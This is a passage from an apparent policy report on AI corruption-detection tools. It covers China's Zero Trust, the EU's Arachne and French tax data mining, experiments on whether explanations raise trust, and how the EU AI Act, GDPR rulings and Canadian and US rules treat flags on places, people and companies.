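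The agency can compare the two conditions without investigating every flag, which would cost even more. If it gives each flag to two reviewers, one in each condition, only the flags they disagree on affect the comparison. When they agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so neither condition gains an advantage. If they disagreed on a fifth of the 5,850 flags, investigators would have 1,170 to examine. The investigators should not know which reviewer kept each flag. They should also examine a small random sample of the flags the reviewers agreed on, to measure the mistakes that both make.

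Some of those investigations would involve officials whom both reviewers had cleared, so checking asset declarations would again be the least intrusive first step.

If real explanations beat the placebo only when reviewers can open outside records, the agency should provide the two together. If access to records accounts for all of the improvement, the agency would do better to spend its money on that access and on staff. Even if explanations do not help reviewers, fairness to an accused official still requires the agency to give that official grounds to answer.

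## Whether opacity makes institutions resist detection tools

U4 also makes the practical argument for explainability that institutions resist opaque tools. If this is right, officials may switch off an accurate tool because they don't understand it. The best-known example of institutions rejecting an anti-corruption AI system is China's Zero Trust, and the main account of it is the South China Morning Post's *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off*, published in February 2019.

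### Zero Trust in 30 counties and cities

The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's discipline bodies developed Zero Trust to monitor public servants. It could search more than 150 protected databases in central and local government, and it mapped officials' ties to their relatives and friends. A jump in savings, a new car or a bid for a government contract could trigger suspicion, even if the car or the bid was in a relative's name. The system then calculated how likely the event was to involve corruption and alerted the authorities if the result exceeded a set level. It could also use satellite images to check whether money for a village road had gone to an official.

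The trials covered 30 counties and cities, about 1% of the country's administrative area. Most were poor and far from the centres of power. One researcher said the project had stayed there to avoid "large-scale resistance among bureaucrats", especially the most powerful ones. The developers therefore expected resistance to the monitoring itself, whether or not the system could explain its flags.

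From 2012, the Zero Trust system caught 8,721 officials for offences such as embezzlement, abuse of power and nepotism. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. Even so, Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county, all in Hunan province, had switched the system off by early 2019.

The number of officials the system caught was not obviously unusual, although the newspaper asks in its headline whether it was "too efficient". It caught about 40 officials a year at each site. The authorities disciplined more than 1.4 million people nationwide over roughly the same period, and 1% of that is 14,000. The comparison is rough, because remote counties probably employ fewer officials than average. Zero Trust could still have frightened officials if it caught people whom investigators usually left alone.

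### What the officials objected to

The South China Morning Post suggests the shutdowns happened because corrupt officials wanted to get rid of a machine that could catch them. It also quotes a researcher who said the local governments "may not feel quite comfortable with the new technology". In Xiushui county, Jiangxi province, where the system was still running, some officials questioned whether it was allowed to use sensitive databases, since no law or regulation authorised a computer to do so.

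A researcher on the project said that AI could quickly identify a corrupt official but was "not very good at explaining the process", and concluded that a person needed to work closely with it. The article mentions no official who complained about missing explanations, and it does not link the problem to the shutdowns. Discomfort with the technology, which is itself a researcher's guess, might include discomfort with its opacity, but that would also be a guess.

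Opacity also doesn't explain why only some places kept the system. Nothing in the article suggests that Zero Trust was any less opaque in Ningxiang, which kept it, than in Mayang, which did not. Officials in Mayang may have minded the opacity more, but then something else must explain why.

Later writers have linked Zero Trust's opacity to officials' resistance to it. Futurism, a technology news site, summarised the article and added that officials were probably right to be suspicious of a "black box algorithm". It also repeated the suggestion that the system worked too well, but a reader could easily conclude that officials had rejected it because it was opaque.

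The evidence for every explanation is thin. Most of the newspaper's sources are unnamed, and none of the local authorities responded to its questions. The only named official with direct experience of the system is Zhang Yi, who worked for the discipline commission in Ningxiang. He said his agency was under "enormous pressure" but did not say from whom. His staff used the results only as a reference, verified them and made the final decisions themselves, so human review was not enough to make the system welcome.

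### Resistance before and after a flag

Officials can obstruct a detection tool well before anyone shuts it down. A discipline official in Xiushui said nobody in government there was willing to hand over the necessary data, although they usually complied "with a bit of pressure". Others might fabricate records, which Zero Trust tried to detect by comparing sources. Explaining each flag would do little to prevent either tactic, because both start before the system has flagged anyone. It also would not answer the legal objection from officials in Xiushui, who wanted to know what authorised the search.

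Explanations are more likely to help when staff receive alerts and ignore them. But an ignored alert is not always a sign of resistance, since auditors may lack time, as they did in Brazil. A shutdown is easier to observe, but the motive is hard to infer because a guilty official and an honest one with a tight budget could make the same decision.

### Member states and Arachne

The European Commission's risk-scoring tool, Arachne, provides better evidence of why public bodies don't use a tool. It combines national records of EU spending with two outside databases on companies and politically connected people. It flags projects, beneficiaries and contractors at risk of fraud, conflicts of interest or other irregularities, so many of its flags concern a named person or firm. The Commission provides it free, with training.

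The European Commission's *Report from the Commission on ARACHNE* (2025) says that in September 2024, 11 of the 27 member states were uploading data to Arachne for farm spending and using the results. Another three uploaded data but did not use the results. The remaining 13 had only attended introductory training or asked for it. Changeur, in *Blacklist is under-used tool to protect EU funds against fraud*, reports that EU auditors found some member states could make better use of Arachne for regional development money as well as agricultural money.

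In a survey in the summer of 2024, 15 of the 25 national authorities and paying agencies that replied were using Arachne. Most of these users were satisfied, and a third had found irregularities or fraud with its help. Users wanted a simpler interface and more complete data. Results arrive only once a week, which can delay payments. None of the ten non-users had tried the tool and then stopped using it, and seven planned to start. Half of the non-users said limited technical capacity held them back.

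The complaint closest to opacity is that Arachne produces so many risk indicators that people struggle to use it unless they understand it thoroughly. This differs from the problem with an opaque score because users have too many reasons to sort through, rather than too few. Another layer of explanation could make Arachne harder to use.

Finland said that the possible burden of adjusting its data protection law was keeping it from using Arachne, according to *Overview Of Member States’ Replies* (2022). This resembles the objection in Xiushui, but Finland already relied on other tools. Half of the respondents to the farm survey also had national data-mining tools or built-in risk checks, so some may have seen little need for another.

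Agencies may not have told the Commission everything, since it is easier to admit to lacking technical staff than to not wanting to know which of their grants look suspicious. Still, the recorded obstacles are mostly practical, and nothing in the survey suggests that agencies rejected Arachne because it could not explain its scores.

In May 2022 the Commission also proposed making a single risk-scoring tool mandatory for all EU spending, according to IEU Monitoring. A 2024 regulation provides for the mandatory supply of data. This should reduce one form of resistance, but it does not guarantee that anyone will act on the flags, since the three member states mentioned above upload data without using the results.

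### Lists that French auditors set aside

French tax auditors have received lists of suspicious taxpayers from a data-mining system since the mid-2010s. *Rapport d'information sur l'usage des nouvelles technologies dans le contrôle fiscal* (Leduc, 2024), a report to the National Assembly, describes the system, which combines rules written by tax specialists with models trained on past audits. The system also searches for unusual cases and for taxpayers connected to known fraudsters. Auditors used to extract and compare the data themselves, but a central office of 34 people now sends them the lists. The share of business audits that came from AI and data mining rose from 6% in 2017 to 56% in 2023, not counting audits by national units.

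This rise doesn't show how many flags the auditors rejected. In AlgorithmWatch's *French tax authority pushes for automated controls despite mixed results* (2020), inspectors said they audited only 10% to 30% of the companies and households on a list because they saw no reason to audit the others. About one in three audits based on the system's data recovered any money. On these figures, the audits confirmed only 3% to 10% of the names on the lists. Nobody knows how many of the other taxpayers owed money, but many of the rejections were probably sensible, so a count of rejected flags would overstate resistance by including careful review.

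French auditors' objections to the system were mainly about their jobs and their judgement. The union Solidaires Finances Publiques (2018) wrote that data mining could not replace expertise and must not be an excuse for job cuts. Tax audit staff fell by about 15% between 2016 and 2022. AlgorithmWatch reports that the finance ministry expected machine learning to help cut another 546 jobs. Some auditors also resented that they could not report errors directly to the system's developers, who took feedback only through hand-picked local correspondents.

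The system was used to find fraud by taxpayers, so the auditors had no reason to fear that it would catch them. Their case suggests that people also resist tools that threaten their work, a cause that is overlooked when resistance is attributed only to opacity or guilt. Leduc wants a moratorium on job cuts and might be expected to emphasise staffing, but the union had made the same complaint six years earlier.

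Opacity is part of the French dispute. Leduc recommends that an independent commission including unions, elected politicians and the data protection authority examine the technology, and that the tax authority regularly prove its models are not biased. These proposals show that people want to know more about the system, but Leduc does not report that auditors rejected cases because the flags came without reasons.

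Local offices used the lists unevenly, so the central office changed its instructions. Managers must now assign each list to a member of staff, who must comment on it. Local offices must also present the central office's guidance sheets on method. If auditors then act on more flags, nobody will be able to tell whether the explanations or the orders caused the change. Collecting the comments and comparing the reasons auditors give for rejecting flags could help to settle this.

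### Orders from above in China

China's recent adoption of AI suggests that political backing can outweigh discomfort. Discipline bodies now use large language models, whose inner workings are hard even for specialists to explain. A March 2025 commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes how investigators in the city of Suihua used the DeepSeek model to analyse old-age subsidies and found three dead people still receiving payments. In another case, the model reportedly took 72 hours to trace bribes through 20 shell companies, which would have taken three months by hand.

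Yang reports that in January 2026 Xi Jinping told the party's top anti-corruption body to find new methods of detecting corruption promptly, and that the body promised in its communique to make more use of technology. The following month, national guidelines set deadlines for AI in public tendering. This expansion suggests that opacity alone is not enough to stop institutions from using a tool.

Zero Trust had powerful supporters too. The party's discipline bodies had helped to build it, and Xi had repeatedly called for big data and AI in government. But those counties and cities had joined a trial they could leave, whereas the new tendering policy sets national deadlines. General support from the top may therefore matter less than whether local governments are free to refuse.

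The new tools also have different targets. Bidding systems mostly flag firms and tenders, and can often point to matching documents. Zero Trust examined the private finances of local officials, some of whom could influence whether it kept running. Any of these differences could explain why the new tools have been better received. Public accounts may also exaggerate the change, because official announcements describe successful investigations and are unlikely to mention a county that ignores its system.

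The legal objection also remains. Yang quotes the law professor Yang Weidong, who wants better supporting laws and strict compliance with China's Personal Information Protection Law. Political backing may persuade officials to hand over data without settling whether the agency should have it.

### Experiments on trust and acceptance

Researchers have tested whether explanations make people more willing to accept an algorithm's advice. In the most relevant experiment on public officials, *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen recruited 124 Dutch police officers. The officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and had to choose between two places to intercept the suspects. A mock AI system recommended one of them, and only some of its recommendations matched what experienced officers would expect. Half of the versions included a short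 explanation, such as that robbers often escape by motorway.

The officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

| Recommendation | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Went against professional judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Matched professional judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Selten and colleagues found that officers trusted AI recommendations more when these agreed with their own judgement. The increase was a statistically significant 0.4 points, while explanations had no significant effect. Officers were also more likely to follow recommendations they trusted more. Selten and colleagues conclude that AI systems do not overturn professional intuition, even with good explanations. But the experiment was small, and its results are compatible with explanations raising trust by up to 0.4 points, as much as agreement did. Trust also stayed above the middle of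 the scale when the AI contradicted the officers.

If auditors behave the same way, they will accept flags on people they already suspect and doubt flags on others, whatever explanation comes with each flag. But the experiment concerned places on a map, and an official may demand stronger reasons to accept that a colleague is corrupt. Also, none of the police officers had to decide whether their force should keep the system.

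Explanations have a clearer effect on the public. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested two invented cases, a rejected visa application and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining a decision did more for trust than giving people access to the algorithm, and it also partly raised trust in the official who made the decision. The effects were not consistent across the two cases, so applying them to a third, such as a corruption flag, calls for caution. *A Replication of Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) again found that explanations increased trust, but this time access to the algorithm mattered as well. FORRT, which keeps a record of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

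*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) reports two further experiments, with 717 and 1,005 people, on a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to advise the public. In the first experiment, every kind of explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the advice. The researchers suggest that people may respond to the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. An agency could therefore win acceptance with explanations that don't help anyone find a false flag.

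*Perceived Opacity Increases Algorithm Aversion in the Workplace* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct support for U4's claim. People in the study disliked algorithmic decisions at work partly because they saw those decisions as less transparent than human ones. But giving the algorithm humanlike features also reversed the aversion, so people may come to accept a system without learning anything about how it reached its decision.

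Together, the experiments make it plausible that opacity contributes to resistance, particularly among people subject to a decision. They do not show that opacity makes institutions abandon tools. A county decides collectively whether to switch off its software, and one powerful person with something to hide may influence that decision more than the average employee's trust does.

### Telling opacity from fear

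An agency could separate the two causes by randomly assigning offices to use a tool with or without explanations. Both versions would use the same data, model and threshold. The agency would also vary whom the tool screens, because officials have more to fear from flags on themselves than from flags on outside suppliers. The table gives invented figures for the share of offices that might still be using the tool after two years.

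| Who is screened | Explanations | If opacity causes the resistance | If fear of being caught causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office's own officials | No | 50% | 50% |
| The office's own officials | Yes | 80% | 50% |
| Outside suppliers | No | 50% | 80% |
| Outside suppliers | Yes | 80% | 80% |

Real results would be less clear-cut, since both causes could operate at once and some officials have friends among the suppliers. Explanations might increase resistance among corrupt officials, because a flag that identifies an official's undeclared flat is harder to dismiss than a score alone, and so more dangerous to that official.

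By the usual statistical standards, the agency would need about 40 offices with explanations and 40 without to detect a rise from 50% to 80%. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take almost 400 of each. The 30 Zero Trust sites would have been too few to detect even the larger rise. Some offices could also receive placebo explanations, to test whether the content matters or only the fact of receiving an explanation.

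An office can leave the tool running and ignore it, so the agency should record how quickly each office supplies data and how many flags its staff open, as well as whether it keeps the tool. Independent investigators would then examine a random sample of the flags that staff rejected to see which were correct. If an office rejects correct flags on its own managers much more often than correct flags on junior staff, fear or loyalty is a more likely reason than a lack of explanations.

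Old records could provide an easier but weaker test. Anyone with access to the Zero Trust files could check whether sites tended to leave soon after the system flagged a senior local official. If they did, the officials' own exposure would explain the departures better than opacity, since the system had been opaque from the first day of the trial.

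## What the law requires for places, people and firms

In the European Union, the main law governing whether an agency may use a tool like Zero Trust is the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that bans some uses of AI and imposes duties on others it classes as high-risk. Data protection law, procurement law and several court rulings also apply. The protection a target gets depends on whether it is a town, a person or a company, which authority runs the tool, and for what purpose.

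### The ban on predicting crime from a profile

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the Act has banned AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a criminal offence "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of someone's life, such as their reliability, behaviour or economic situation. The ban is based on the principle, set out in Recital 42 of the Act's preamble, that authorities should judge people on what they have done, not on what software predicts from their nationality, debts or type of car.

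The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how to interpret each part of the ban. Building a profile of typical offenders and applying it to an individual counts as profiling that individual. A tool that scores officials by how closely they resemble people already caught could therefore fall under the ban.

The word "solely" limits that reach. An assessment may also rest on other elements, but they must be "real, substantial and meaningful". The Act expressly exempts a system that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. In one of the Commission's examples, the police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because they took part in dark web chats about buying weapons. The police may then use AI to help investigate them.

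The exemption applies only if the facts come before the score. A tool does not qualify because a reviewer later looks at its profile-based score and finds it plausible. Under the Act, an authority may not use a score of this kind even as a lead for deciding whose file to open.

The example closest to anti-corruption work is a tax authority that screens every tax return for possible criminal offences. Its tool relies on dual nationality, place of birth, number of children and opaque variables inferred from other data. The European Commission considers such a tool normally illegal. Two of the features it objects to, the use of nationality and of opaque variables, recall the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

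A European version of Carvalho's model of Brazilian civil servants would be harder to judge. Party membership and years in the same post are personal characteristics. Past suspensions and audit findings are verifiable facts, but a suspension for poor attendance has no direct link to bribery. A court would have to decide whether these facts are enough to take the score outside the ban.

It is also unclear how far the ban covers offences that have already happened. The European Commission describes the assessments as forward-looking in principle, and limits them to future offences and those that may be under way. Most corruption tools look for past wrongdoing, so an agency could argue that it is detecting crimes rather than predicting them. The tax example suggests that the ban can cover past offences, since a tax return describes income already earned. The reason for the ban applies equally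 to past and future offences, because a person's nationality or type of car is no better evidence of an old bribe than of a future one.

These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban applies only if all its conditions are met at once, which sets a high threshold. Enforcement has also lagged behind the ban. According to a review by the European Commission, the enforcement rules apply only from 2 August 2026, and member states were still choosing the responsible authorities at the time of the review.

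### Where the ban stops

A risk score for a neighbourhood or a town falls outside the ban, because in principle it does not assess an individual. The European Commission gives the example of software that scores parts of a city for burglary and knife crime so that the police can plan patrols. If the police add an area's score to an assessment of someone who lives there, the tool profiles a person and the ban can apply.

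This test depends on what the software evaluates, not on who can recognise the target. The Brazilian municipal model uses a town's accounts, so a European version would probably be outside the ban even though residents would know who the mayor is. If the audit office combined the town's score with the mayor's debts and family ties, it would be profiling the mayor.

The ban usually does not cover companies and other legal entities either. A customs authority may use AI to assess which companies are likely to commit customs fraud, even where that fraud is a crime. Sole traders and independent professionals, such as lawyers, are a borderline case, because a prediction about the business can also be a prediction about its owner. Two builders who submit the same bids could therefore have different protection if only one has registered a limited company.

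For anti-corruption agencies, the exclusion of administrative offences matters more. The European Commission considers that the ban does not cover an administrative investigation into irregularities in tax, procurement or public spending, even if the authority might come across information about crimes along the way. A procurement office could therefore score named officials for irregularities using a profile that the police could not use to score them for bribery.

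An authority cannot avoid the ban just by calling an offence administrative. Courts also consider whether the rule is meant to punish and how severe the penalty is. But much corruption screening begins as routine administration, before anyone knows whether a strange contract reflects a bribe or a mistake.

### Which tools count as high-risk

A tool that is not banned may still be high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to interpret them. The guidelines could change before the Commission adopts the final version, which it intends to do by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a post by a compliance software company.

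Points 6(d) and 6(e) cover most of the tools that criminal investigators might use on named officials. Point 6(d) covers tools that assess a person's risk of offending or reoffending without relying solely on profiling. Point 6(e) covers tools that profile people during the detection, investigation or prosecution of crimes, including those that single out potential suspects from a larger group. It would therefore normally cover a prosecutor's tool that profiles officials for signs of bribery.

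Neither entry covers maps of risky areas. Software that searches for suspicious patterns in payments is also outside point 6(e), even if investigators can later link a payment to a person. It can become high-risk if someone adds names and other personal data so that it evaluates individuals as well as transactions.

Whether either entry applies depends on what the authority is doing. The European Commission excludes tax offices, customs authorities and financial intelligence units (which analyse reports of suspicious payments) when they do administrative work. A customs authority is covered when it investigates customs crimes. If an EU country ran the Armenian system, comparing asset declarations with state registers might count as administrative work, even though the deputy minister with the undeclared flat could still end up in court.

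A ministry that screens its own staff might face high-risk duties because Annex III also lists tools that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. A European ministry using something like MARA would have to consider that entry even if no criminal investigator saw the scores.

People who claim benefits have clearer protection. In one example from the European Commission draft, a tool flags sickness benefit claims for signs of fraud, and a case handler then decides whether they are fraudulent. The tool is high-risk because a flag can lead to further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably have been high-risk for the same reason.

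The developer of such a tool cannot avoid the high-risk class just by requiring a person to check the flags. A system that performs only a minor or preparatory task can be exempt, and human involvement can help to show that it does, but a system that profiles people never qualifies. EU law may therefore treat software that flags a sickness benefit claim more strictly than software that flags a minister's asset declaration for an administrative check. The difference is defensible, because claimants depend on the payments and ministers hold public power, but it is inconsistent with the idea that every named person or firm needs the same safeguards.

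### Companies and the fraud exception

Many entries in Annex III apply only to assessments of natural persons, meaning human beings, not companies. A tool that assesses only companies is not high-risk under those entries, but one that also assesses their directors may be. Arachne, the Commission's risk-scoring tool, would not be exempt merely because many of its flags are on firms. But a paying agency that uses it to check farm grants is doing administrative work, so the law enforcement entries would not apply.

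The European Commission draft is less clear about sole traders. It counts them as natural persons in relation to their business. But in its example of a credit score for the owner of an unincorporated business, it concludes that the tool does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data. On that reading, a builder without a limited company could lose protection because the software used his bids and invoices rather than his household finances.

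The Act also has an exception for detecting financial fraud, but it applies only to point 5(b), on assessing people's creditworthiness (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The exception can cover a bank's tool for finding forged income statements in loan applications if fraud detection is the tool's main purpose. It does not exempt a prosecutor's profiling tool from point 6(e), or a benefits office from the separate entry on public assistance.

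### What high-risk duties give the person flagged

Suppose a prosecution service in an EU country uses a high-risk tool that flags a deputy minister. Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to make the system transparent enough for prosecutors to interpret its output, and to describe its accuracy and known limitations in the instructions. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, watch for automation bias, and disregard a result or stop the system. Article 26 requires the prosecution service to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

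These duties require more than a rule that someone must approve each flag. However, they do not ensure that reviewers will catch false flags, and experiments give reason to doubt that reviewers will.

The explanations required by Article 13 go to the prosecutors, not the deputy minister. Article 26 requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. For law enforcement, however, it refers to a separate directive on police data, which lets countries delay or withhold information to protect an investigation.

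Article 86 gives the deputy minister a right to an explanation if the authority later bases a decision on the system's output and that decision has a legal or similarly serious effect on him. The authority must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A prosecutor who only compares the deputy minister's declaration with the property register would not have to give him an explanation under this article. A decision to suspend him could trigger the right, unless national or EU law restricts it.

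The main elements of a decision might include the flat missing from his declaration. The article does not entitle him to the model's weights or the threshold for a flag, so an agency can keep those secret.

### The delay until 2027

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements for systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the requirements apply from 2 August 2028. The stated reasons for the delay include late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

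If a system was on the market or in service before the new start date, the Act's rules for high-risk systems generally apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. An agency that introduces a high-risk tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could use it for more than two and a half years before having to comply.

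The Omnibus did not amend Article 86, which kept its original start date of 2 August 2026. Someone flagged now may still struggle to use the right it grants, because that right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

The European Union now also lets the developers and users of AI systems process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias, which could help agencies test their tools sooner. To check whether its tool wrongly flags opposition politicians more often than others, an agency would need data on party membership, which the law treats as sensitive because it reveals political opinions. The Omnibus permits such a check under strict conditions but does not oblige the agencies that use these tools to carry one out.

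### Court rulings on scores and secrecy

In the meantime, flagged people can get more help from data protection and human rights law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. It also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions.

In 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even when the lender has the final say. In that case, a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

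A human signature may therefore not be enough for an anti-corruption agency. If staff open an intrusive inquiry almost every time a score is high, a court could treat the scoring as the decision. Records of how often reviewers depart from the score would then be useful evidence. The ruling has limits, because national or EU law can authorise automated decisions with suitable safeguards, and criminal investigators work under the separate police data directive.

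In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held in 2025 that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. Providing a complex formula would not meet this requirement, but explaining how much different personal data would have changed the result could.

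That is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the explanation showed an official that one outdated property record had caused the flag, he could ask the agency to correct it. The credit agency could not refuse to explain just by claiming a trade secret, because it would have to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which would weigh the two sides' interests. Countries may restrict the right of access to protect criminal or tax investigations, so an official might have to wait for the explanation.

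Ligue des droits humains, case C-817/19, is the closest of the EU rulings to mass screening for corruption. A Belgian human rights group challenged the automatic checking of air passengers' data for signs of terrorism and serious crime. The main safeguard in the 2022 judgment, as the European Commission summarises it, is that authorities may not take an adverse legal decision based on the automated result alone. A person must review each match against objective criteria to identify false positives and prevent discrimination.

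The evidence before the Court showed why this review mattered: in 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six people identified by the automated processing turned out to be false positives. The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that could change the criteria for these checks without human intervention, partly because their opacity might make it impossible to understand why the system had matched a particular passenger. The passenger would then lose an effective means of challenging the result in court.

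The judgment offers anti-corruption agencies a sensible way to handle secrecy. The authority does not have to disclose its criteria to a passenger during the administrative procedure, as long as the passenger can understand how the criteria work well enough to decide whether to sue. In court, the judge must be able to examine the grounds and the evidence. The passenger must also be able to examine them, unless this would threaten state security.

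In February 2020, the district court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI, the Dutch system for finding welfare fraud, violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but ruled against the legislation partly because the system was secret. The state had not disclosed the risk model or indicators, so neither the people flagged nor the court could properly check how the system worked. People did not automatically learn that SyRI had named them in a risk report.

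The authorities used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods, which created a risk of discrimination that the court could not rule out. Secrecy made it hard to test how the authorities chose neighbourhoods and how the system flagged people within them. The judgment removed the system's legal basis but did not give each flagged person an explanation. The government did not appeal. The judgment does not bind other countries, but it shows that a court can reject a whole screening system for being too opaque, even without proof that any particular flag was false.

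### What a flagged company can rely on

A limited company cannot use the GDPR to demand the reasons for its risk score, because the regulation protects natural persons. The owner may have a claim if the tool also processed data about them.

A firm's main protection is the right to be heard, a general principle of EU law. Before an authority acting under EU law takes a decision that would harm the interests of a person or firm, it must let them respond to the evidence it intends to rely on. In Sopropé (2008), the Court of Justice applied this principle to a Portuguese footwear importer from which customs authorities had demanded unpaid duty.

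Procurement law gives bidders more specific rights. Under the EU's 2014 directive on public procurement, a buyer may exclude a firm if there are "sufficiently plausible indications" that the firm colluded with competitors. The firm can try to show that it has since taken measures that make it reliable. Unsuccessful bidders can ask for the reasons and seek a review of the decision. If a bid looks abnormally low, the buyer must ask the firm to explain the price before rejecting the bid on that ground.

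Under these rules, flags are more useful when they point to evidence, such as the matching passages in the Hefei bids. A buyer with only a risk score would have trouble giving reasons that a court could review.

The right to be heard often arises too late to prevent harm. A company has no general right to learn that software has flagged it, and a buyer might leave it off an invitation list without saying so. Polish firms can challenge a STIR block only after it has begun.

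The table compares the three targets under EU law, leaving out the details of national law.

| | Place | Person | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on predicting crime solely from a profile | Outside, unless the area's score becomes part of a person's profile | Covers criminal offences, not administrative ones | Usually outside, but may cover sole traders |
| High-risk duties | Outside if the tool does not profile people | Cover criminal investigations, benefits and perhaps staff monitoring | Mostly outside if the tool assesses only companies |
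| Data protection rights | Only if the data relate to an identifiable person | Access, explanation and limits on automated decisions, with exceptions | None for a limited company itself |
| Chance to respond | No specific right to answer a score | Before an adverse decision, with exceptions | Before an adverse decision, with exceptions |

Data protection law could help some mayors even when a system scores places rather than people. The GDPR covers information relating to an identifiable person, whether or not the file contains a name, so a mayor could argue that a corruption score for the town hall is information about the mayor. The argument is stronger if officials use the score to decide how to treat the mayor than if they use it only to choose which accounts to audit.

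### Canada and the United States

Canada's federal government sets safeguards according to how a decision could affect people or businesses. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, first issued in 2019 and revised since, requires departments to assess each system and assign it one of four impact levels. The assessment considers effects on rights, health and economic interests, and how easily the department could reverse them.

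The 2019 version increased both explanation and human involvement with the level of impact:

| Impact level | Explanation | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General explanation of common results | The system may decide alone |
| 2 | Individual explanation of a refusal, on request | The system may decide alone |
| 3 and 4 | Individual explanation with every refusal | A person must make the final decision |

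This approach would suit a tool that could lead to a supplier losing its public contracts for years. That harm might put the tool at level 3 even though it assesses a company rather than a person. A tool that prompted only a reversible request for a missing form could stay at level 1 or 2, even if it named an official. However, departments assess their own systems, so they may underestimate the consequences. The directive also gives little guidance on when the police should open a criminal investigation, because it is about administrative decisions.

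In the United States, the requirements for federal agencies also depend on the consequences of using the AI. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets the requirements for high-impact AI. A use is high-impact if the output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal or otherwise significant effect on rights or safety. The agency must then test the system, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. Where appropriate, it must also offer the people affected a human review and a chance to appeal.

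The memorandum counts effects on organisations as well as individuals. But its minimum practices do not require agencies to explain every decision, which makes it weaker than Canada's directive for someone who wants to know the reasons for a refusal. Agencies can also waive some of the requirements.

The "principal basis" test makes it easier than Canada's test does to treat a flag as a lead. If investigators gather their own evidence before acting, an agency can argue that the flag was not the principal basis for what they did. China's 2026 tendering guidelines similarly separate the AI's output from the decision by treating that output as a reference. The agency's argument is convincing only if investigators sometimes find no evidence and close the case. An agency that acts on nearly every flag faces the same difficulty as the lender in the SCHUFA case.

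### How much depends on a name

EU law supports U4's view in how it treats places and people. The police can map burglary risk without triggering the ban or the high-risk rules for law enforcement, while a tool that profiles individual suspects may be illegal or subject to extensive duties. Naming the target makes much less difference by itself. The AI Act gives a limited company little protection even if a tool flags it for fraud, and an official has less protection in an administrative check than in a criminal investigation that uses the same records.

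The law has reasons to protect people more than companies, which cannot go to prison and have no family life for investigators to disrupt. But the distinction works badly for a family firm, whose owner may lose their livelihood over a false flag. Canada's directive handles that case better because it counts economic loss whatever the business's legal form. A modest reform would give a company the reasons for a flag and a chance to respond before it affects the company's contracts or bank account. Extending every duty in the AI Act to cover companies would go further than necessary.

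Leaving administrative screening outside the law enforcement entries makes sense when a clerk compares two registers, since high-risk rules would add work to a check that harms almost nobody. It is harder to justify when the same office combines an official's career, relatives and political ties into a corruption score and passes it to prosecutors. The score makes the official a suspect before a criminal investigation has formally begun.

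The legal role of explanation and review also depends on the stage. Article 5(1)(d) requires facts before some kinds of AI assessment can begin, and neither a clear explanation nor a careful reviewer can replace them. The right to an explanation usually applies later, when an authority makes a decision that the person may want to challenge. For an agency that screens officials, the safest course under current law is to keep profile-based scores out of criminal investigations and start from verifiable discrepancies.
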